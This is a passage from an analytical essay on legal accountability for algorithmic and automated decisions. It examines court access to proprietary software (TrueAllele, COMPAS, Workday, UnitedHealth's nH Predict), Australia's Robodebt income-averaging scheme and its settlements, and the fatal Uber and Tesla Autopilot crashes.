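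Cybergenetics argues that running software on test data can establish whether it is reliable, and that reading its source code can't. Running a program on samples whose contributors are known does show how often it goes wrong, which is hard to tell from 170,000 lines of mathematics. However, people from the company or from law enforcement had taken part in 35 of the 36 validation studies that the prosecution offered, and the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than any the studies had tested. Tests also cover only the kinds of sample someone thought to include, and the code can show an expert which unusual samples to try.

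### How often courts refuse

In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) examined disputes of this kind across many areas of law. They started with cases they already knew, a casebook on law and algorithms, and news reports, then followed citations in both directions and searched legal databases with AI tools. Their set consists of prominent disputes rather than a random sample, so it can't show how often people in general fail to get evidence. Many disputes of this kind end in unpublished orders that are hard to find.

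The researchers could count more systematically for TrueAllele. They found 24 proceedings in which access to the source code was contested, and courts refused to order access in 21. Courts refused under nearly every test that states use for admitting scientific evidence, although judges who must consider whether a method can be tested might be expected to grant access more readily. The three courts that granted access did so fairly recently, and in each case the defence had pointed to errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software.

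Cen and colleagues describe the problem as a catch-22. A claimant can't justify a request for access without facts about the system, and the company doesn't have to reveal those facts until she justifies the request. They call this the "privatization of proof". Pickett avoided this problem only because another defendant's lawyers had already forced New York to give access to FST. The first person to challenge a new system has no such precedent.

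### Why your own score is not enough

A person may be unable to tell whether his score is wrong even if the company tells him exactly what went into it. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison over a drive-by shooting after seeing a report in which COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool, rated him a high risk for reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how COMPAS weighted its factors and which population it had compared him with.

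In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's objection to the secrecy of COMPAS, a proprietary risk assessment tool. As Cen and colleagues recount, the court thought it sufficient that he could check the information about himself, see the resulting scores and read a public guide to the tool. It relied on studies from other states, including New York, to find COMPAS reasonably accurate. Nobody had completed such a study in Wisconsin, and the court required future reports to warn judges about this and about the secrecy of the method.

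Suppose a tool rates 100 people in New York and 100 in Wisconsin as high risk, and 65 of the New York group but only 40 of the Wisconsin group are later rearrested. The label means something different in each state, but a Wisconsin defendant could not discover this from his own file, even if every entry in it were correct. An explanation of the decision could accurately list the factors that raised his score, and he would still need to know what happened to the other 99 people. Waiting to see whether he reoffends would not help either, because a group with a 40 per cent rearrest rate includes both people who are rearrested and people who are not.

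Access to the code may not be enough either. Cen and colleagues describe a lawsuit by teachers in Houston, whose school district used secret software to rate them by their pupils' test results. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but he couldn't reproduce the scores. Each teacher's score depended on the data of all the others, so he would have needed everyone's records. The court left the trade secrets protected and suggested that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy of making such decisions with secret algorithms. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

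Plaintiffs can get full access when a court insists on it. In Idaho, people with developmental disabilities sued after an automated tool cut their care budgets. They obtained the tool's training data, the weight of each factor, and the inputs and outputs for each person. When they also asked for records of accuracy and bias tests, they learned that the state had never run any.

### UnitedHealth and the question of who decided

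People seeking compensation from private companies meet similar resistance. In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued the health insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used it to refuse this care to elderly patients whose policies promised that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions. They also allege that the company set targets to keep nursing-home stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length and disciplined or dismissed employees who missed them. UnitedHealth replies that the program is only a guide and that doctors decide.

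According to Zachary's *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (2026), the allegation about nH Predict is that patients who appealed against a refusal won more than 90 per cent of the time. Reports often describe this as a 90 per cent error rate. Cen and colleagues add that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If UnitedHealth had refused 100,000 claims, that would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is a good reason to investigate the other 99,800 refusals but doesn't show that nine in ten of them were wrong.

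In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether it had used the nH Predict program in place of doctors for the named plaintiffs, which would have delayed evidence about how the program affected everyone else. The court refused. Zachary reports that in March 2026 a federal judge ordered the company to turn over documents about the program. According to Cen and colleagues, the plaintiffs won access to records of how and why UnitedHealth developed and used it, including whether the company meant it to replace doctors' judgment, but not to the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines. The case was still going in late September, when Potter (2026) noted in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that it had survived a major challenge.

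Lacking the source code may hurt these plaintiffs less than it hurt Chubbs. They are suing for breach of contract and bad faith, and much depends on whether doctors really made the decisions. An email ordering staff to follow the prediction could help prove that doctors did not. Even an accurate explanation of why the program predicted 17 days for a particular patient would not help settle that question. It would matter more if UnitedHealth showed that doctors had made the decisions and a patient then argued that the program had misled the doctors.

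### Workday and the missing applicants

Derek Mobley's case depends much more on how the software behaves. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and says all of them rejected him. He claims the tools disproportionately exclude people because of race, age and disability. He is suing Workday rather than the employers, on the theory that they delegated part of their hiring to it.

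In July 2024 the court let these claims continue. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had read the application. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other older applicants to join the age claim. The case was still in discovery in spring 2026, and a decision was due that year on whether the remaining claims could proceed as a class action.

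Mobley's lawyers asked for the data Workday had used to check its tools for bias. According to Cen and colleagues, Workday answered that its Candidate Skills Match tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no evaluation data existed. The lawyers pointed out that Workday's own fact sheet mentioned statistical testing for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer. Workday also claimed legal privilege over internal audits that its lawyers had directed, and the court asked for further arguments about those audits.

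To show that the tools exclude older applicants unfairly, the plaintiffs need to know who applied, how the tools scored them and who progressed. Workday stores this information but says it belongs to the employers. When the plaintiffs demanded it from employers, the employers told them to ask Workday. Workday agreed to provide training data for a related model that learned to represent job skills. That data might help explain what the model learned, but it can't show how many people over 40 were rejected.

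### A test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for deciding such requests. The judge first compares what each side has, including the model, data, expertise and computing power. The request fails if the claimant can already prove her case, or if she couldn't prove it even with everything the company has.

The judge next works out the minimum access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. For a rejected job applicant, this might mean submitting test applications to the system and seeing a sample of real ones. Her actual request passes if it offers at least as much benefit for each unit of risk:

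benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access

The benefit is what it would cost the claimant to recreate the access for herself. The risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by the chance that it happens. The following figures are invented:

| Access | Cost to recreate | Company's expected loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum: test applications and a sample | $400,000 | 1% of $4 million = $40,000 | 10 |
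| Records of all applicants | $600,000 | 1% of $5 million = $50,000 | 12 |
| Source code and full model | $3 million | 10% of $10 million = $1 million | 3 |

She would get the records but not the source code. In the third part, the company can offer a substitute, such as a secure computer on which her expert runs the tests, if it is just as useful for proving the claim and its ratio is no worse. If the company values secrecy more than winning, it can let the court assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable. Europe's new product liability rules also use this approach.

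The test's best feature is that the minimum request always passes the second part, so a claim of secrecy can't block all access. But the company knows most about the risks and has a reason to exaggerate them. If it persuaded the judge that the chance of leaking the full records was 2 per cent, their ratio would fall to 6 and the claimant would lose access to them. The first part also brings back some of the circularity that the researchers want to remove, because a judge often can't know whether full access would prove a claim until somebody has had that access. A judge could avoid this by assuming for the moment that the claimant's allegations are true. Cen and colleagues illustrate the test with hypothetical lawsuits, so it is unclear how well judges would make the estimates in practice.

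### Letting experts run the explanation

Access to software helps only people who can interpret what it reveals. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) notes that an injured person's lawyer may be unable to audit a system or interpret the raw results. It cites research on public defenders who struggled to challenge forensic software even when they had evaluations of its performance. Judges may also have trouble, since those in another study it cites did not find it intuitive to be told what change in the data would have altered an output.

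Henry Fraser, Rhyle Simcock and Aaron Snoswell, researchers in Australia, proposed in 2022 to combine court procedure and expert evidence with explanation methods. They started from an Australian case in which explainable AI featured in the evidence. According to Dela Cruz (2022), in *Dr Aaron Snoswell and Dr Henry Fraser presenting at ACM FAccT 2022*, they propose that the explanation should fit what the claimant has to prove, and they apply this principle to claims about misleading conduct, negligence and unsafe products.

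An expert would ask different questions depending on the legal claim. If a website promises to show the cheapest hotels first, an expert could measure how strongly price affects its rankings compared with the commission that hotels pay. In a negligence claim, the expert might rerun the system with the developer's mistake corrected to see whether the harm still occurs. For an unsafe product, the error rate over thousands of cases would probably be more useful to the court than an explanation of one output.

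This arrangement also reduces the conflict of interest that Bordt and colleagues identified, in which a company chooses the explanation that suits it. The claimant's expert could choose her own baseline for SHAP and compare the result with the company's. She would have an incentive to choose a favourable baseline too, but each expert could rerun the other's work in front of the judge. The main drawback is expense. It would not make sense for Ruth to hire an expert over an £18,000 loan, so the proposal suits large claims and class actions best.

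### When an explanation blocks access

A legal duty to explain could be useful even if courts ordered enough access, because discovery comes late, usually after a person has found a lawyer, filed a claim and persuaded a judge not to dismiss it. Mobley got that far partly because a rejection happened to arrive in the middle of the night. An explanation sent to every applicant could supply the specific facts that courts demand, without relying on luck or on somebody else's lawsuit. It would also commit the company to an account of its decision before its lawyers knew what the claim would be.

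The company may then use the explanation as a reason to refuse anything more. The California court refused Chubbs's request partly because his lawyer understood the published method, and Loomis lost partly because he had his inputs, his scores and a guide. A bank that had sent Ruth a thorough explanation could likewise argue that she already knew how its model worked and didn't need to test it. A better explanation would make that argument stronger. Courts don't always accept it. The judge in Houston rejected a general description of the software because the teachers still couldn't verify their own scores.

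Legislators could specify that an explanation never limits what a court may order. They could also give people a right to test the system whenever the explanation conflicts with other evidence. Under such a rule, Mobley's lawyers would have been entitled, because of Workday's fact sheet, to look for the bias tests themselves, and the court would not have had to rely on the company's statement that there was nothing to find.

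## Robodebt and the harm done by a rule anyone could explain

Robodebt, the scheme through which the Australian government reclaimed welfare payments between 2015 and 2019, used no machine learning. Its central calculation spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Anyone could repeat it on a calculator, and no company claimed it as a trade secret. The flaw was just as easy to explain, and government lawyers pointed it out before the scheme began.

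### Dividing a year by 26

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, but tax records gave only totals for longer periods. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) describes how the Department of Human Services spread each total evenly over its period, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

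Suppose Jess earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then stops work and claims benefits for the next 13, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

Suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (the real rules were more complicated). Jess was entitled to all A$550. Someone earning A$500 would be entitled to only 550 − 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$350. Averaging therefore makes it look as if Jess, who owes nothing, received A$200 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$2,600.

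Now suppose Liam earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year and claimed benefits for 13 of those fortnights while hiding his wages. His tax record also shows A$13,000, and averaging also produces a debt of A$2,600, which he does owe. Nobody can tell Jess from Liam by looking at the annual total.

Averaging works for people with steady earnings. But many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work, as the Federal Court of Australia noted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). An expert who wrote a report on averaging said in The Conversation that the method is especially likely to misjudge students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

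### Debts that recipients had to disprove

When the figures differed, Human Services asked the recipient to confirm or update her income. If she did not explain the difference well enough, the department decided that she owed the averaged amount. It could then recover the money from her future benefits, tax refund or bank account. It also used private debt collectors.

The scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Someone who received a letter in 2016 might therefore have needed payslips from an employer that had closed years earlier.

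Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. Human Services had no evidence of what Jess earned in any particular fortnight, so it could not have proved her debt. By making recipients disprove their debts, it could collect from anyone who had lost the paperwork or was too ill or frightened to look for it.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. On average, it claimed roughly A$4,100 per person and took roughly A$2,000 from each person who paid.

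### Who knew that averaging was wrong

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly earnings, so averaging might not comply. Its policy staff warned that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, described these warnings in its *Report* (2023), which Beach quotes at length.

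In February 2015 officials told the two responsible ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. One of them, Social Services minister and future prime minister Scott Morrison, agreed that the departments should work on it. But by 3 March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

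The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains part of this reversal. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, deliberately misled two Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging, when he knew averaging would be central to it.

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, and won. Terry Carney, who worked there for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled that the debts were not legally enforceable. He also held that recipients had no duty to produce payslips to avoid a debt. The New Daily (2023) reports that he told the Royal Commission that Human Services usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy, but never appealed a ruling that a robodebt was unlawful.

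An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. The Royal Commission found that the government avoided this publicity by not appealing, according to The Canberra Times. A recipient who won no longer faced an averaged debt, but Human Services kept averaging other recipients' income. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of the department's internal reviews admitted never reading an important 2017 tribunal decision.

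By the end of 2016 the scheme was also facing heavy public criticism. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry early the next year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman. She left the 2014 legal advice out of the department's first response. In its second response, the department claimed that the advice concerned a different proposal and that the plan had since changed.

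The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the Human Services minister, abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme.

The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based only on averaging. Later that month, it conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a former recipient, that her averaged debt was invalid.

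### Proving what officials knew

Recipients started a class action that month. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million, on top of the government's promise to cancel the debts and refund the A$751 million it had collected. Most refunds had already reached people in late 2020, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*.

The Federal Court of Australia held in 2021 that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but it saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful. It also doubted that the government owed recipients a duty of care in negligence. These weaknesses in the recipients' case limited what they could expect to win at trial, even though everyone in court understood how the debts had arisen and the government had admitted that they had no proper legal basis.

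The Royal Commission, which began in 2022, made public thousands of internal documents, many of which had not been available to the recipients' lawyers in 2021. The documents gave the lawyers grounds to allege misfeasance in public office. To win such a claim, a person has to show that an official acted beyond their powers and caused harm. The official must also have known that the act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or have been recklessly indifferent to both.

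Two recipients asked to appeal against the first settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to a new one, with A$475 million in compensation. Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The misfeasance claim never went to trial, so no court decided what the officials had known. Beach thought their knowledge would have been the main dispute, and that holding the government liable for its officials' conduct would have been "smooth sailing".

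The arithmetic was understood as well in 2021 as in 2025. The new evidence consisted of legal advice, briefings and other records of what officials had been told. Even a perfect explanation of Jess's A$2,600 debt would not have included the 2014 advice or the briefing to ministers.

### What followed for the officials

The Royal Commission criticised ministers as well as officials. It found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make that obvious inquiry" into why the need for new legislation had disappeared. It referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

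That commission reported in March 2026 that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The former prime minister says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026) that the report clears him of misleading Cabinet. The two inquiries applied different tests, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

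The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Prosecutors can't use what the two said during its investigation as evidence against them, including Withnell's statement that he wrote the changes that made it look as if the scheme would not use averaging. The Commission did not think the remaining evidence could prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Rules like this one encourage witnesses to speak openly, but here they also meant that the most complete account of the deception could not lead to a conviction.

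### What followed for the recipients

About 125,000 people registered for the new compensation, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). They can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for those from whom the government took money they did not owe, and A$1,000 for most others with an averaged debt if they can show it harmed them. An individual assessment takes longer but can bring much more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Close relatives can also claim for mental illness caused by a death to which a robodebt contributed.

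Most of this money was still to come in late 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments after individual assessments from mid-2028. The company that helped fund the litigation has gone to an appeal court over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Beach had awarded it A$35 million out of the compensation.

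SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure roughly equals the two settlements plus the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts, about A$1 billion of which the government never collected. Refunds and settlements alone cost about A$1.4 billion, still close to the savings Cabinet had hoped for from the whole package.

### Would a duty to explain each debt have helped?

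Chaney (2026), an Australian member of parliament, argues that preventing another Robodebt requires a law on automated government decisions, with mandatory transparency, safeguards and oversight. Jess's case shows how transparency could help. A letter about a difference between two income figures suggests that she made a mistake. If it had said, "We do not know when you earned this money, so we assumed that you earned A$500 every fortnight," she would have seen the error at once, much as a refused borrower can spot a stranger's debt in a notice of reasons.

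Some recipients would then have been better able to respond. According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government had calculated the debts of about 202,000 class action members from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied. With a clear letter, more people would probably have looked for such records. Even one dated payslip might have shown that Jess's earnings were not spread over the whole year.

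The duty might also have hindered the scheme before it started. The proposal reached Cabinet without any mention of averaging, and officials would have found it harder to keep leaving it out if the law had required them to describe the method in every letter. Social Services staff who believed the plan no longer involved averaging could have learned otherwise from a draft letter.

The scheme ran for about 52 months, from July 2015 to November 2019. The Royal Commission concluded that its unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, after about 18 months. A duty to explain could have made them apparent sooner. But the scheme continued for another 34 months after tribunal members had explained its error in their rulings and critics had done so in public, and it is hard to see what another explanation would have added. The departments of Human Services and Social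 Services knew of the legal problem before the first letter went out.

Recipients would also have depended on the honesty of the departments writing the explanations. The Ombudsman, who had far more authority than any recipient, asked directly about the scheme's legal basis and still received misleading answers. Even with an honest letter, Jess would have had to prove that the debt was wrong. If she had lost her payslips and could not get her bank records, she would have had to pay the debt even though she understood exactly why it was wrong.

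A duty to justify the debt would have been more useful to Jess. Suppose the law had made every debt void unless the letter set out evidence of what the recipient had earned in each fortnight. Human Services could not have written that letter to Jess, because it had only her annual total. The tribunal was already applying something close to this duty, but only for people who appealed.

The Royal Commission's recommendations address that last weakness. According to The Canberra Times, they include a system for alerting departments to important tribunal decisions and another for publishing them. The Australian Government has accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. Publication would help the next recipient find out that someone with the same kind of debt had won, but it would not oblige a department to stop using the method on people who never appeal.

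## The Uber and Tesla crashes and fault found from logs and conduct

A self-driving car uses machine learning to recognise what is on the road, so nobody can check its decisions with a calculator, as anyone could check a robodebt. After fatal crashes in two American cases, the people looking for fault relied mainly on records of what the car and its driver had done and on what the company had decided beforehand, even though this seems to be the kind of opacity that an explainability requirement should cure.

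### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency, was unhurt.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, got the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the software's log with video from a camera facing Vasquez.

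| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Predicted no conflict; Vasquez had just looked down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Predicted that it would drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Switched between those two predictions |
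| 2.6 | A bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Predicted that it would ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it.

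The software used an object's label and earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. A single position gives no direction of travel, so after most label changes the software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane.

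Uber's braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. The company worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. So when only very hard braking would prevent a collision, the software waited one second, without alerting the operator, to check that the danger was real or let her take over. If the limited braking that Uber allowed would still not prevent the collision, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. By the NTSB's figures, the car was roughly 73 feet from Herzberg when that second began, and full braking could have stopped it in about 68. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, but even with that delay the car would have hit her at a much lower speed.

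The Volvo also had its own emergency braking. Uber had disabled it during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove the same model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

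### What Uber had decided beforehand

Uber had much less reason to be surprised than the manufacturer in Matthias's example of the learning lift. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The company's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for such crossings. Yet Uber had not designed the software to account for them.

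Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it reduced the crew of each test car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera recorded each operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings. The few checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked on Vasquez.

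On the night of the crash, Uber's safety driver looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. About 23 minutes before she reached Herzberg, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

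The agency therefore named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and inadequate protection against automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine closely because it rarely fails. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

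### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars people from using its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Anyone suing Uber would have had to obtain the logs and find witnesses themselves. Herzberg's family did not have to, because Uber settled with them, as Fortune (2019) reported eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another county to decide whether to charge the company. That county's attorney wrote a one-page letter concluding, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" (Polk, 2019). Polk also doubted that the video of the collision was accurate and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. Investigators who returned to the road at night could see much better than the video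 suggested.

Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber stopped putting a second employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

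*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) used this crash as an opening example when it was still unclear whether Vasquez would face charges. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside. The idea is close to Porter and colleagues' "liability sink".

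One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had turned off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to judge it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage set off the accident.

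Vasquez fits the description less well. The operators at Three Mile Island were paying attention but had bad information. She had a clear view of the road, a working brake pedal and instructions not to use a phone. She had real control over the car, but using it meant watching for a machine's rare failures, and the NTSB found consistent evidence that humans are very poor at this. Uber had given her this task and then removed the colleague who might have kept her alert.

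Elish's idea is more convincing as a description of who suffered the consequences. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching, if Volvo's automatic emergency braking had been enabled, or if the software had kept track of her earlier positions and predicted that she would cross. Each of these failures was plausibly a but-for cause of her death, and two of them were Uber's engineering decisions. Uber settled with her family and stopped testing in Arizona, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

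A better explanation of the software probably would not have changed that, because Uber's failings had been public for more than three years by the time Vasquez pleaded guilty.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla had to answer in court for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot, a system that can steer and control speed but needs the driver's constant attention. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

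Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla's strategy in such cases is to blame the driver. This worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking, but it was harder in *Benavides* because the victims had not been driving. The judge refused to dismiss the plaintiffs' most important claims and sent the case to a jury.

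The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash, which an expert they hired recovered. When shown the evidence, Tesla said that it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the evidence was there, as Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports. Unlike the fights over TrueAllele's source code, this dispute was about a recording of one event, which the plaintiffs could show jurors without first explaining how the whole program worked.

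The plaintiffs mainly claimed that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers properly. They called the design defective chiefly because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for and did too little to check that they were watching. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the car was not defective, that the company had given extensive warnings and that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. It also said that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

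In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums cover only Tesla's share, so the jury must have put the total losses at about $129 million (42.6 ÷ 0.33). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

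Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending.

The punitive damages may be the easiest part to attack. Tesla argued that Florida law allows none in this case. Failing that, it wanted them capped at three times the compensation it owed (about $128 million) or at the same amount as that compensation (about $43 million). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held McGee primarily responsible. But a company can contribute less to a crash than the driver and still behave recklessly, so that finding doesn't settle whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to justify punishment.

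The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also challenges the finding that Tesla was liable at all, arguing that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. If the appeals court agrees, the plaintiffs could lose even though McGee's share of the blame is the only important point in dispute about how the crash unfolded.

### What the jury needed to know

Jurors don't give reasons for their verdicts, so nobody can say how much weight they gave each piece of evidence. But the claims and Tesla's objections show what each issue depended on.

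| Issue | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Defective design | Where Autopilot would operate, how it checked that drivers were watching, and earlier accidents |
| Inadequate warnings | Tesla's warnings to drivers and Elon Musk's public statements about Autopilot |
| Causation | The crash data and McGee's own conduct |
| Punitive damages | What Tesla knew about the risk and how it behaved |

None of this required an explanation of how Autopilot's neural network had interpreted the scene. Causation came closest to requiring one, because a juror might reasonably have asked why the car did not stop for a parked SUV. But if the network had detected the SUV, the plaintiffs could argue that the car should have acted on it, and if not, that Tesla should not have let McGee rely on Autopilot there. Tesla's reply about the accelerator depended on a record of the pedal, which an explanation of the network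 would not contain.

Earlier crashes could show what Tesla should have known. In 2016 a man died in Williston, Florida, when his Tesla, operating on Autopilot, hit a lorry. The NTSB attributed the crash to inattention and overreliance on automation, and recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla objected that the jury in *Benavides* had heard about accidents too different from McGee's. Similarity matters, but lawyers can usually judge it from the road, the speed and the driver's behaviour.

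### Whether existing law is enough

In *Untangling AI Liability* (abstract on LexBlog), the American legal scholars Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey argue that courts can handle much of the harm from AI with existing principles or small changes to them. Their examples include self-driving cars. Courts can ask whether a company behaved reasonably or whether its product's design was defective, and neither question depends on what happened inside the model.

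*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) explains that one common test for defective design asks whether a reasonable alternative design existed and whether leaving it out made the product unsafe. Uber's test car was not for sale, so a negligence claim would have suited it better than a design defect claim, but the evidence would have been similar. The alternative was Volvo's own braking system, which was already in the car. A claimant could have compared the car's performance with the system on and off without knowing why Uber's software mistook Herzberg for a vehicle.

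In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly that AI should be left to general legal principles, because laws written for one technology tend to protect established companies and go out of date. An explainability requirement could protect established companies if it favoured firms that could afford compliance staff, and it could go out of date if it specified a method that later proved unreliable.

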